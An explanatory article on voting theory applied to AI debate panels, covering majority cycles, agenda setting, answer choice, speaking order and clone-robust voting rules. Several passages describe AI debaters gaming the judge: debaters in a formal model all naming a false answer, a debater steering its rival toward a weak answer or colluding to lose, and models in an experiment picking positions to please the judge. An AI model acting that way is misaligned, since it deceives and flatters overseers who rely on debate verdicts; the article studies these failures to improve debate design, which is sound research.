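# Agenda control and option framing when a panel of judges chooses among several answers

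## Panels, candidate answers and majority cycles

Agenda control is influence over a group's decision that comes from setting what the group votes on, in what order and in what form. It includes option framing, which is how each option is worded and whether several proposals are presented separately or as one. Political scientists and economists have studied both mainly in legislatures and committees, where a chair with no more votes than anyone else may still decide which proposals the group considers. The same opportunities arise wherever several judges combine their votes into one verdict, including, recently, on panels that judge debates between AI systems.

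In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Two debaters each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The method depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a judge who could never have found the answer alone may still recognise the better side of an argument about it.

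The basic design has one judge, but a designer can use more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes a version in which several AI judges each receive a prior belief about the topic, read the transcript, give an individual evaluation, and then deliberate together over three rounds. A panel is any group of judges, human or AI, whose votes are combined into one verdict by a rule.

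The classic reason for preferring a panel to a single judge is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. Suppose one of two answers is correct, every judge has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and the judges err independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one judge, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. With three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The gain vanishes if the judges all make the same mistakes, as three copies of one AI model might. The theorem in this form also assumes two answers, one of them correct, so it doesn't apply to a panel that has to settle a question of value or strategy.

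### Two answers, and more than two

Questions of judgment tend to have several defensible answers because people weigh the relevant considerations differently. Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on vacation. Their debaters start with Alaska and Bali, and Hawaii comes up later. Bali has the nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. No measurement would show that one of the three is correct, and a traveller could easily add a fourth.

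Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by asking about a single claim, because the list of answers is complete once they have worded it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two GPT-4o debaters argued for three rounds over whether a factual claim was true or false, and a human judge recorded a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

With two answers, majority voting is in good order as a procedure. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, states roughly as follows. The rule ignores which judge cast which vote. It ignores which answer is which, so that exchanging the labels exchanges the result. It leaves a tie only where one changed vote would break it. And an extra vote for an answer never counts against that answer. There is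 also just one pair to compare, hence one vote, hence nothing for anyone to put in order. (The judges may still be swayed by which answer they happened to read first. May's theorem is about counting votes and has no bearing on how the judges arrived at them.)

A panel can choose among three answers by voting on two at a time, dropping the loser and comparing the winner with the remaining answer. This takes two votes, so the panel never votes on one of the three possible pairs. Somebody has to decide which pair that will be, and whether the decision affects the verdict depends on how the judges rank the answers.

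### Three judges and four answers

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use an example small enough to check by hand, with three voters and four policies, W, X, Y and Z. Let the voters be a panel, and let the question be how a river town should spend a single large grant for protection against floods. Debaters have argued for four answers:

- W: raise the levee in stages over ten years.
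- X: buy out the houses at greatest risk and resettle the people who live in them.
- Y: restore the floodplain upstream, so that high water has somewhere to go.
- Z: raise the levee at once.

A judge's ranking is a list of all the answers from best to worst. It covers every pair, and it is transitive, which means that a judge who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The three judges rank the answers like this:

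| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Z | X | Y |
| Second | W | Y | Z |
| Third | X | Z | W |
| Worst | Y | W | X |

Each of these rankings is plausible. Judge 1 wants a result the town can count on, prefers even a slow levee to buyouts, and ranks the floodplain last because nobody can guarantee its effect. Judge 2 expects every levee to fail eventually and would rather move people out of the water's way. Judge 3 wants to give the river room and thinks uprooting families is the worst thing the town could do. All three prefer a levee now to the same levee in ten years.

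For each pair of answers, the majority relation records which one more judges prefer.

| Pair | Winner | Votes | Judges in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z and W | Z | 3 to 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Z and X | Z | 2 to 1 | 1, 3 |
| Y and Z | Y | 2 to 1 | 2, 3 |
| Y and W | Y | 2 to 1 | 2, 3 |
| X and Y | X | 2 to 1 | 1, 2 |
| W and X | W | 2 to 1 | 1, 3 |

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in such a table. There is none here, because Z loses to Y, Y loses to X, X loses to both Z and W, and W loses to both Z and Y. Whichever answer the panel adopts, there is another that at least two of the three judges prefer. The wins also form a loop, called a majority cycle, in which W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W.

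A cycle can arise even when each judge's ranking is consistent and the votes are counted correctly, because a different pair of judges forms the majority in each comparison. Judges 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, Judges 2 and 3 prefer Y to Z, and Judges 1 and 3 prefer Z to X. No judge belongs to all three majorities, so the cycle does not represent any single judge's opinion.

Without W, the rankings form the pattern that the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785, now commonly called Condorcet's paradox. One judge ranks the answers X, Y, Z; another Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Three judges can rank three answers in 216 ways, and Miller counts 12 that produce a cycle. The probability of a cycle is therefore one in eighteen if all rankings are equally likely, an assumption Miller describes as in effect a worst case.

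These three answers are enough to show how the order of votes can affect the result. Suppose the judges vote sincerely, each choosing the answer they prefer in the current pair without considering later votes.

- If the panel starts with X and Y, X survives and then loses to Z.
- If it starts with Y and Z, Y survives and then loses to X.
- If it starts with X and Z, Z survives and then loses to Y.

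The same judges with the same opinions have returned three different verdicts, and each time the answer that entered last won. If there had been a Condorcet winner, the order would have made no difference, because that answer would have beaten every other answer it met.

A cycle also undermines an argument that works well for a single judge. Irving and colleagues argue that debate will find the best vacation destination if the judge can rank pairs of destinations, because a debater who opens with anything but the best will lose to an opponent who names a better one. With the flood panel as judge, there is always another answer that the majority prefers to the opening one, so the debater who answers second can always win.

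When no answer beats all the others, the answers still in contention form the top cycle, the smallest set of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the flood example, all four answers belong to the top cycle. If a fifth answer, "spend nothing", were added and every judge ranked it last, it would be outside the top cycle because each of the other four would beat it.

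However, membership of the top cycle is a weak recommendation. Miller works through the same three rankings, with v in place of W, and points out that W is in the top cycle even though every judge prefers Z to W. W is included because it beats X, the only answer it beats, and X beats Y, which beats Z. The majority relation records only which answer wins each pair, so a procedure that relies on it alone can fail to reflect the whole panel's preference for one answer over another.

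### Answers that lie on a line

Only some kinds of disagreement produce majority cycles. Suppose the town has already decided to build a levee and asks the panel only how high it should be: two, three, four or five metres. Judge 1 worries about cost, favours two metres, and likes each higher levee less than the one before. Judge 3 favours five metres and likes each lower levee less. Judge 2 ranks three metres first, then four, two and five. The judges disagree about as much as before, but three metres is now a Condorcet winner. It beats two metres with the votes of Judges 2 and 3, and beats both four and five with the votes of Judges 1 and 2.

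The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur when the number of judges is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the answers can be arranged along a line so that each judge has a favourite point and likes answers less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the judges are ordered by their favourites along this line, the middle judge's favourite is a Condorcet winner. The middle judge and every judge whose favourite lies at the same point or further right prefer it to any answer on its left, and together they form a majority. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to any answer on its right.

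A set of answers cannot lie on such a line if it contains three answers that each come last among the three for some judge. On a line, the middle answer of any three is never a judge's last choice among them, because at least one of the outer answers lies further from the judge in the same direction. Among the flood answers, Judge 1 puts Y last, Judge 2 puts Z last and Judge 3 puts X last, so none of the three can go in the middle.

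Judges can disagree about which answer is best and still have single-peaked preferences, as long as they compare the answers along the same dimension. Some theorists therefore expect discussion to help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the suggestion that deliberation can lead a group to focus on one shared dimension. Experiments by List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), who recorded participants' rankings before and after group discussion, are consistent with this, though according to the encyclopedia the idea needs more empirical work and has its critics. A debate before a panel could have this effect or the opposite one, since a debater who is losing on height and cost has good reason to bring up the displaced families or the wildlife downstream.

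Black's guarantee no longer holds once answers differ along two or more dimensions. According to the lecture slides *Spatial Voting (Multiple Dimensions)*, an answer that no majority would replace then exists only if the judges' favourite points balance symmetrically around one judge's favourite. Otherwise, by a theorem of Richard McKelvey's that the slides cite, the entire space of answers forms one cycle. The flood question has at least three dimensions (how certain the protection is, how soon it comes and how many people must move), and most policy questions have more.

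### What an agenda setter can change

The agenda is the list of answers the panel votes on, along with the order and form in which it compares them. The agenda setter is whoever decides all or part of the agenda. This may be a chair, the designer who wrote the debate protocol months earlier, or a debater whom the protocol allows to name an answer. An agenda setter does not need a vote, and has four ways to influence the result.

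The outcome depends partly on who proposes the answers. If the protocol admits only the answers that two debaters name, the flood panel sees at most two of the four. In honest majority votes, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Another is how the answers are divided. The levee appears on the list twice, as W and Z, which every judge ranks next to each other. Such a near-copy is called a clone. A different agenda setter might have listed the levee once, or combined the buyouts and the floodplain into a single plan, called a bundle.

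The agenda also determines which pairs the panel compares, and when. Four answers make six pairs, but a panel that drops one answer at each vote needs only three votes, so the majority preference on the other three pairs remains unknown. The judges may never learn that there was a cycle.

Finally, an agenda setter can influence which considerations the judges have in mind when they decide. If a debater dwells on the families who would lose their homes, Judge 2 may come to share Judge 3's ranking. Y would then be the first choice of two of the three judges, and the cycle would disappear. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for winning by arranging the choice others face instead of by persuading them, and he counted introducing a new dimension among its main techniques.

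In Ali and colleagues' example, the agenda setter has no vote and ranks the answers W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. Her favourite, W, is the slow levee, the only answer on the list that all the judges rank below the same alternative. Yet if the panel starts from Z and votes sincerely, she can lead it to W by proposing Y, then X, then W. Each proposal passes by two votes to one.

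## Deciding who names the candidate answers in a debate

The agenda setter in that example proposes every answer. In a debate between AI systems, the debaters may supply the answers, or the designer may write them beforehand. In both cases, the panel can choose only from the answers it receives.

### How protocols produce the list

Irving and colleagues let each of their two debaters choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one. They consider this an advantage over courtroom argument, since no debater is assigned to fool the judge. Their rules do not specify whether the second debater hears the first answer before giving its own, though in their vacation example the second debater says "Bali" in reply to the first debater's "Alaska".

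*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a formal game. The designer picks the question and the set of legal answers, which could be as narrow as "yes" and "no". The two debaters simultaneously pick answers from that set, take turns arguing, and receive scores that sum to zero. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the verdict. The debaters therefore choose which answers the panel sees, but only from those the designer allows.

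*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) allows any number of debaters. They commit to answers one at a time, each after hearing the earlier ones, and the judge may choose only among those answers. If all the debaters name the same answer, it becomes the verdict without a debate. Otherwise, each debater presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer, and the judge adopts the answer that looks most probable at the end. The winner is drawn at random from the debaters who named that answer.

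Sornwanee proves that the number of debaters can determine whether the verdict is true. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and all the debaters know which it is. Suppose also that the correct answer is slightly easier to support with evidence, and that each debater would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong but cares far more about winning.

With two debaters, both name the correct answer. If they split, the correct answer would win because it has better evidence, so the debater who named the false one would lose. With three debaters, all name the false answer. If the first two disagree, the third decides which side has the majority. It would share the win with one other debater either way, so its slight preference for a wrong verdict leads it to name the false answer. The first two foresee this and name the false answer too. With more debaters, an even number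 all name the correct answer and an odd number all name the false one. This pattern reverses if the correct answer is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right.

The proof needs both of these tilts to be small. If a piece of evidence and a win each count as 1, then with *n* debaters the difference in evidence must be below 1/*n* and the preference about the verdict below 1/*n*². There must also be enough rounds to outweigh the judge's initial leaning, and every debater must reason backwards correctly from the last debater's choice. The judge takes the evidence at face value, ignoring that a debater selected it. Sornwanee proves nothing about three answers, or about questions without a correct one. Still, adding debaters to get a longer list of answers would fail in this model, because all the debaters end up naming the same one.

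### Naming an answer as a game

To see which answers two debaters would name, suppose that argument makes no difference and that the panel always picks whichever answer in a pair most of its judges prefer. A debater scores 1 if its answer beats the rival's, −1 if it loses, and 0 if both debaters name the same answer.

When there is a Condorcet winner, both debaters should name it. In the levee-height example, a debater who says three metres cannot lose, and will beat a rival who says anything else. When both debaters say three metres, the panel receives only one answer and has nothing to vote on.

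In the flood example, the scores look like this:

| A debater names | Rival names X | Rival names Y | Rival names Z | Rival names W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| W | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Every row contains a −1, so any answer can lose. For example, a debater that always named Y would lose to a rival that noticed this and named X. Debaters can protect themselves only by varying their answers unpredictably.

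A debater never has a reason to name W, because Z scores at least as well whatever the rival names, and better if the rival names Z or W. The other three answers form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Suppose a debater names X, Y and Z with probabilities *x*, *y* and *z*. The rival's average score is then *y* − *z* for naming X, *z* − *x* for naming Y and *x* − *y* for naming Z. The rival can exploit the debater's choices unless all three scores are zero, which requires each probability to be one third. Against this mix, W scores −1/3 on average.

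If both debaters play this way, X, Y and Z each become the verdict a third of the time. The debaters also name the same answer by chance in a third of debates, so a designer can't conclude from their agreement that the answer is a Condorcet winner.

The equal mix of X, Y and Z is a maximal lottery, a random choice among answers that no single answer is expected to beat. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) defines maximal lotteries through this kind of contest, called the Condorcet game, in which two players each choose a candidate. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) traces the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), and describes such a lottery as a kind of randomised Condorcet winner. For any fixed answer, on average no more than half the judges prefer it to the answer drawn. In the flood example, an average of one third of the judges would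 prefer W to the answer drawn.

In the Condorcet game, a player's score is the share of voters who prefer their candidate, whereas the table above rewards only winning. Both scoring rules give the same mix for the flood panel, but they can give different mixes for other panels. Suppose nine judges choose among X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. Debaters who care only about winning should still name each answer a third of the time. If their reward depends on the number of votes, they should name X five times in nine, Z three times and Y once. Naming X is less risky because it loses only to Z, and by a single vote. The reward rule thus affects which answers reach the panel, even if the judges' rankings stay the same. When rewards depend on votes, a modest change in the panel's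 membership can also affect which answers reach it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that small shifts in the make-up of a population can change the lottery without reversing any majority preference.

All this describes ideal play, and present language models may not come close to it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, including one third. None did so reliably without a random number generator. With one, they came close to the stated probabilities, but most still chose exploitable strategies when they had to work out the probabilities themselves in a game against an opponent. An opponent could easily learn some of their habits. In one version of the game, Gemma 4 gave 1,440 replies in one role and always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Foster's games had two actions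 and no debate, but a debater with a similar habit would be easy to exploit in the flood example.

Training might bring debaters closer to the ideal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats pairwise preferences as scores in a game between two models. It trains towards the game's equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its strategy alone. For a fixed prompt with a finite set of responses, and without the extra terms usually added to stabilise training, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. This result identifies the target of training but doesn't show that a debater will reach it.

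### Answering second

On the flood panel, a debater that hears the other's answer before naming its own can always choose one that wins. X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z and W each beat X, and Y and Z each beat W.

The first debater cannot win, but it has considerable influence over which answer does. If it opens with Z, the verdict is Y, and if it opens with Y, the verdict is X. A debater that cared more about restoring the floodplain (Y) than about its own score could therefore argue for the levee (Z) and lose. If the first debater opens with X, its rival can win by two votes to one with either Z or W. A rival that cares only about winning has no reason to prefer Z, so the panel may adopt the slow levee (W) even though every judge would rather build it at once. This couldn't happen under ideal simultaneous play, because neither debater would name W.

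Irving and colleagues recognised that the order of speaking might matter and suggested several remedies. One is to have the debaters move simultaneously, which restores the equal mix on the flood panel. Another is to hold two debates with the roles reversed and ask the judge who did better overall. In a cycle, each debater would win the debate in which it answered second, so they would tie overall, and the panel might reach two different verdicts. They also considered a handicap like komi in the game of Go, where the second player receives extra points. On the flood panel, one extra vote for the first debater would turn a 2–1 defeat into a tie, and anything more would give it the win. To set the handicap correctly, the designer would need to know the size of the majorities in advance.

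Arguing second brings a separate advantage. Kovařík and Carey prove this for a simplified debate in which the debaters take turns revealing facts and the judge updates on each one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran experiments comparing simultaneous debates with sequential ones, where the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying. The sequential format significantly favoured the second debater. Once one debater had chosen a position, the protocol assigned the opposite one to its rival, so nobody could win by finding a better answer than the one just named. The advantage presumably came from having an extra chance to attack and the last word. A protocol that lets the same debater answer second and argue second gives that debater both advantages.

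### When argument changes the verdicts

So far we have assumed that the judges' preferences are fixed, which is strange for a debate. Kovařík and Carey instead score each pair of answers by how the debate would end if both sides argued as well as possible. If the order of speaking is random and the rules treat both debaters alike, naming an answer is still a symmetric zero-sum game, so the reasoning above still applies. But it now applies to the judges' verdicts after hearing the arguments, which may be quite different from their initial rankings.

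The cycle disappears if the plight of displaced families persuades Judge 2 to adopt Judge 3's ranking, and both debaters should then name Y. Debate can also create a new cycle, even with a single judge. The floodplain's advocate might beat the buyouts by talking about uprooted families, but lose to the levee because its protection is more certain. The levee might then lose to the buyouts once their advocate points out that levees eventually fail. Each debate draws the judge's attention to a different consideration, so the three verdicts need not fit any one ranking.

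Debaters who expect to change minds will name the answer they can best defend to the panel judging them. Carro and colleagues found signs of this behaviour in four language models. They first asked each model directly which side it took on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with that side and let the model choose a position to defend. The models tended to choose the position that suited the judge.

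This may have been poor strategy. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to stay objective rather than play the part described, and the models were more persuasive when they argued for their original side. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each question had only two positions. Even so, the result suggests that the answers debaters name may be guesses about what the panel wants to hear rather than their own best judgement.

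### Picking the opponent's answer

An answer that nobody names cannot win, however many judges prefer it. A debater that could influence its rival's choice could therefore easily protect a weak answer. For example, the slow levee (W) loses to Y and Z but beats the buyouts (X), so its advocate needs only to make sure that the buyouts are the opposing answer.

The same trick works for X, Y, Z and W on the flood list, because each beats at least one of the other three. X beats only Y, Y beats Z and W, and Z beats X and W. The fifth answer, "spend nothing", would be even easier to beat, since every judge ranks it last. If the judges unanimously chose W over "spend nothing", that might look like strong support for W, but they would also unanimously choose Z over W.

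With two possible answers, one debater's choice leaves only one for the other. With three or more, a rule that assigns "the opposing position" to the second debater doesn't settle which position that is. If the first debater decides, for example by describing the view it intends to refute, it effectively sets the agenda. Letting the rival name its own answer removes this power if the rival wants to win. Two debaters who both want answer W to win could still agree that one of them will name another answer, X, and lose. The zero-sum reward is meant to discourage this, but it works only if the losing debater cares about the reward.

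### Who should draw up the list

Debaters who choose simultaneously and want to win look for answers a majority will accept, which judges may miss if asked for their own favourites. Suppose three judges have different favourites but all rank the same compromise second. The compromise beats each favourite by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, yet no judge would put it forward. Two good debaters would both name it. On the flood panel, by contrast, the judges' favourites are X, Y and Z, the same answers that ideal debaters would choose among at random. The drawback of relying on two debaters is that at most two answers reach the panel, and in a cycle, which two is a matter of luck.

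A neutral party can draw up a longer list, but must still choose two answers from it if the format has room for only two. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) took its questions from a reading test with four answers to each. It kept the correct answer and the wrong one that the test's annotators had most often labelled the best distractor. This rule is sensible when someone knows the correct answer. The flood question has no answer key, and picking the two "strongest" answers would mean settling much of the question before the debate began. Drawing two of the four at random would avoid favouritism, but Z would win with two of the six possible pairs, Y with two, X with one and W with one, so the slow levee would win one time in six.

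Better rules for deciding the winner of a debate cannot make up for a missing answer. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study how an uninformed judge should choose between two better-informed advocates, such as two economists arguing for and against a higher minimum wage. They show that if the side that ought to win usually has many more arguments available, a well-chosen rule can make errors rare. But their theory takes the two courses of action as given, so leaving out a third policy that is better than both does not count as an error.

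Open entry, where anyone may add an answer, keeps answers from being left out. It also lets participants add near-copies or decoys, and the panel then needs a procedure for choosing among more than two answers. The number of debaters backing each answer can also distort the result. In Sornwanee's model, each debater contributes evidence for the answer it named, so an answer gains simply by having more debaters behind it.

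In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025), each member of a group chooses either to make a proposal or to keep a vote. If only one member proposes, the group adopts that proposal without a vote. If several do, the remaining members choose by majority between two of the proposals, drawn at random. Gersbach assumes that preferences are single-peaked and symmetric around each member's favourite point, and that no two members share a favourite. With an odd number of members, there is then an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes and the group adopts the Condorcet winner. In that equilibrium, Judge 2 in the levee-height example would propose three metres.

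A group with an even number of members can get stuck with an extreme outcome although moderate ones are available. Gersbach gives an example with four members whose favourite points are −4, −3, 3 and 4, and whose loss from an outcome is its squared distance from their favourite. If the two extreme members propose their favourites, the two moderates split their votes and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. The member at −4 then has an average loss of 32. Withdrawing would let 4 win and raise the loss to 64, and a proposal moderate enough to win would have to be at about 2, for a loss of 36, so this member has no reason to change. Neither moderate gains by making a proposal either. Gersbach's solution is to add an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even and, if there are several proposals, to vote on randomly drawn pairs until one is left. The median member's proposal is then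 the only equilibrium outcome.

These results require the possible answers to lie on a line. The flood answers do not, so there is no median judge to make a proposal. Gersbach's proposers also care about which policy the group adopts, whereas a debater usually cares about winning. The procedure is better suited to a panel whose members can suggest answers themselves than to a contest between two hired advocates.

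### What experiments have tried

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is the debate experiment that comes closest to a voting panel. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, one true and one false, and assigned the two statements in each pair to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When human judges voted in groups, the share of correct group decisions rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent after the debate, or from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Majority votes by three-member panels of AI judges went from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent correct, which was not a statistically significant change, and panels of seven did no better.

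The researchers chose odd numbers of AI judges to avoid ties. An odd panel guarantees a clear winner between two statements, but with three answers it can still produce a cycle, as the flood panel does. The researchers also required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with its assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. If so, debaters free to choose their own answers might often name the same one, but the experiment didn't let them choose.

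Other experiments give debaters more choice over what to defend without adding more candidate answers. Carro and colleagues let debaters choose between two positions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The first model can propose any solution, but only that one is debated. Recent theory often has the same form. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as two AI systems arguing over whether an output is correct. Judging a single answer works for a program that either passes its tests or fails them, but a judge who had to accept or reject the buyouts would need to know what the town would do instead.

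None of these experiments had a panel choose among three or more answers, or had the same judges decide every pair from a longer list, so none could have detected a majority cycle. They also do not show whether debaters would take advantage of answering second, or steer a rival towards a weak answer. Testing this would not require many debates. Four answers to a policy question make six pairs, or twelve debates if each pair is repeated with the speaking order reversed. If the same panel judged all twelve, researchers could record which answer in each pair the majority prefers after hearing the arguments, then let the debaters choose their own answers and see which ones they name.

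## Splitting, duplicating and bundling answers

A panel that chooses between two of the four flood answers, drawn at random, picks a levee, immediate or slow, half the time. If the immediate levee were the only levee on the list, it would win one of the three possible pairs. Listing two versions of the levee raises its chances from a third to a half, although no judge has changed an opinion.

Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, distinguishes control over the content of an agenda from control over its structure, meaning the order in which a group examines the options. If the group's collective ranking is transitive, the order makes no difference, but whoever controls the content can still manipulate the result. In the cases below, each judge's preferences stay fixed and only the content changes. (A longer list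 may also change what a single judge prefers, which is a separate problem.)

### Splitting one answer, merging two

Suppose five of nine judges favour a levee and four favour buyouts. Because a levee can be an earth bank or a concrete wall, the chair lists the two separately. Three of the five levee supporters prefer the bank and two prefer the wall. Under plurality rule, each judge votes for one answer and the answer with the most votes wins. Buyouts now win with four votes, even though all five levee supporters prefer either kind of levee to buyouts.

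Anyone who wants the buyouts to win therefore has a reason to propose a second levee. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls doing much the same at age 12, when he ran for class treasurer against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Splits also happen without anyone planning them. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. A plurality ballot doesn't record second choices, so the totals don't show how many of Zimmerman's voters preferred Dunne to Martin. A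 chair who suspects a split therefore can't confirm it from the count.

Merging answers has the opposite effect. If four of the nine judges favour the levee, three the buyouts and two the floodplain, the levee wins a three-way plurality vote (the form Pliny the Younger argued for in a Roman Senate trial). But if the chair first asks the panel to choose between "the levee" and "one of the other two", the levee loses by five votes to four, provided the other five judges all vote against it. The four levee supporters can then decide the vote between the buyouts and the floodplain. If they prefer the floodplain, it wins by six to three, although it began with the fewest supporters.

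Whether this is a trick depends on the second choices. If all five opponents rank the levee last, it would lose to either alternative five to four, and the plurality vote would have chosen an answer that a majority ranks last. In that case merging gives the better result. If the two floodplain supporters prefer the levee to the buyouts, they have to guess which answer will win the second vote before they can decide how to vote in the first, because "one of the other two" is not itself something the town can do.

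### Copies that help the original

Under the Borda rule, an answer gets one point each time a judge ranks it above another answer. If three judges prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by three points to two. If the panel also ranks a copy of B, and every judge places it just below B, then B wins with seven points to A's six.

| Answer | Points from the three judges | Points from the two judges | Total |
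|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins. Each of the three judges in the majority still favours A by one point, because the copy gives a point to both A and B on their ballots. Each judge in the minority now favours B by two points instead of one. Every further copy adds a point to each minority judge's margin and leaves the majority's margins unchanged. If nine of ten judges prefer A, eight copies of B produce a tie, and nine copies make B win by 91 points to 90.

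A's supporters can respond by adding copies of A. In the five-judge example, adding one copy of each answer puts A back in the lead, 11 points to 9. The result then depends partly on who adds more copies, and a debater that can generate text easily can add many.

A similar weakness affects AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm turns their choices into a reward function that scores answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) explains that the standard algorithm ranks answers by their average share of comparisons won, which is closely related to the Borda score. The researchers tested it on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The trained reward function scored descriptions about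 romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, it scored those about art highest. This was one artificial example, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. A debate panel that ranks answers by their share of pairwise wins uses essentially the same score.

### Rules that ignore clones

To solve this problem, Tideman looked for voting rules that copies can't affect. He defines a set of answers as clones if no judge ranks an outside answer between any two of them, or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if deleting a clone never changes whether some member of its set wins or whether any particular outside answer wins.

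Tideman checked 13 existing rules and found only two that passed, then proposed a new one, ranked pairs. Later authors added other rules, which Berker and colleagues survey.

| Rule | How it chooses | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | No |
| Borda | Most points, as above | No |
| Copeland | Most pairwise wins | No |
| Approval | Judges approve as many answers as they like; most approvals wins | Only if each judge approves all the clones or none |
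| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat in pairwise votes | Only when clones come in pairs |
| Instant-runoff | Repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts pairwise results from the largest majority down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |
| Schulze | Compares chains of pairwise wins by their weakest link | Yes |
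| Split Cycle | Discards the narrowest win in each cycle and keeps the answers left undefeated | Yes |

In the nine-judge example, instant-runoff voting drops the concrete wall, which only two judges rank first. Those two votes go to the earth bank, which then beats the buyouts by five to four. In the Borda example, ranked pairs starts with the unanimous preference for B over its copy, then accepts A's 3–2 victories over B and the copy. A wins, as it did before anyone added the copy.

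Breaking ties at random can favour duplicated answers. If A ties with B and a copy of B, drawing one of the three at random gives B and its copy two chances in three. Tideman suggests picking a judge at random and choosing whichever tied answer that judge ranks highest. Even then, copies can still affect the result of ranked pairs when pairwise majorities are equal. Zavist and Tideman (1989) fix this in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* with a special tie-breaking rule based on one judge's ranking. Berker and colleagues point out that if that judge is fixed in advance, the rule no longer treats all judges alike.

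Independence of clones also doesn't ensure that the panel gets the best member of a set. In an example from Berker and colleagues with 12 voters and two clones, instant-runoff voting elects one clone although nine voters prefer the other. A debater could therefore use a copy to change which version wins, even if it couldn't change which set the winner came from. A stricter property, composition consistency, prevents this by requiring the rule to give the same result as a two-stage contest, in which each set of clones first competes as a single answer and the rule then chooses among the members of the winning set. Ranked pairs has this property with the one-judge tie-break, but instant-runoff, Schulze and Split Cycle don't.

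### Near-copies on real panels

All these guarantees apply only to perfect clones. Suppose that, in a panel of 101 judges, 50 rank the answers A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. Only the last judge puts C between A and B, so A and B are nearly clones. A beats C by 51 to 50, but if A were removed, C would beat B by the same margin.

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) uses this pattern to prove that no rule that follows the majority between two answers can always let either of two near-clones replace the other. This is hardly a defect in the rules, since the one judge who decides the result sees A and B as different. It is more worrying that instant-runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can also fail a weaker test, which requires only that the panel can safely delete one of the two. With four or more answers, each of these rules can fail that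 test however small the share of judges who separate the pair.

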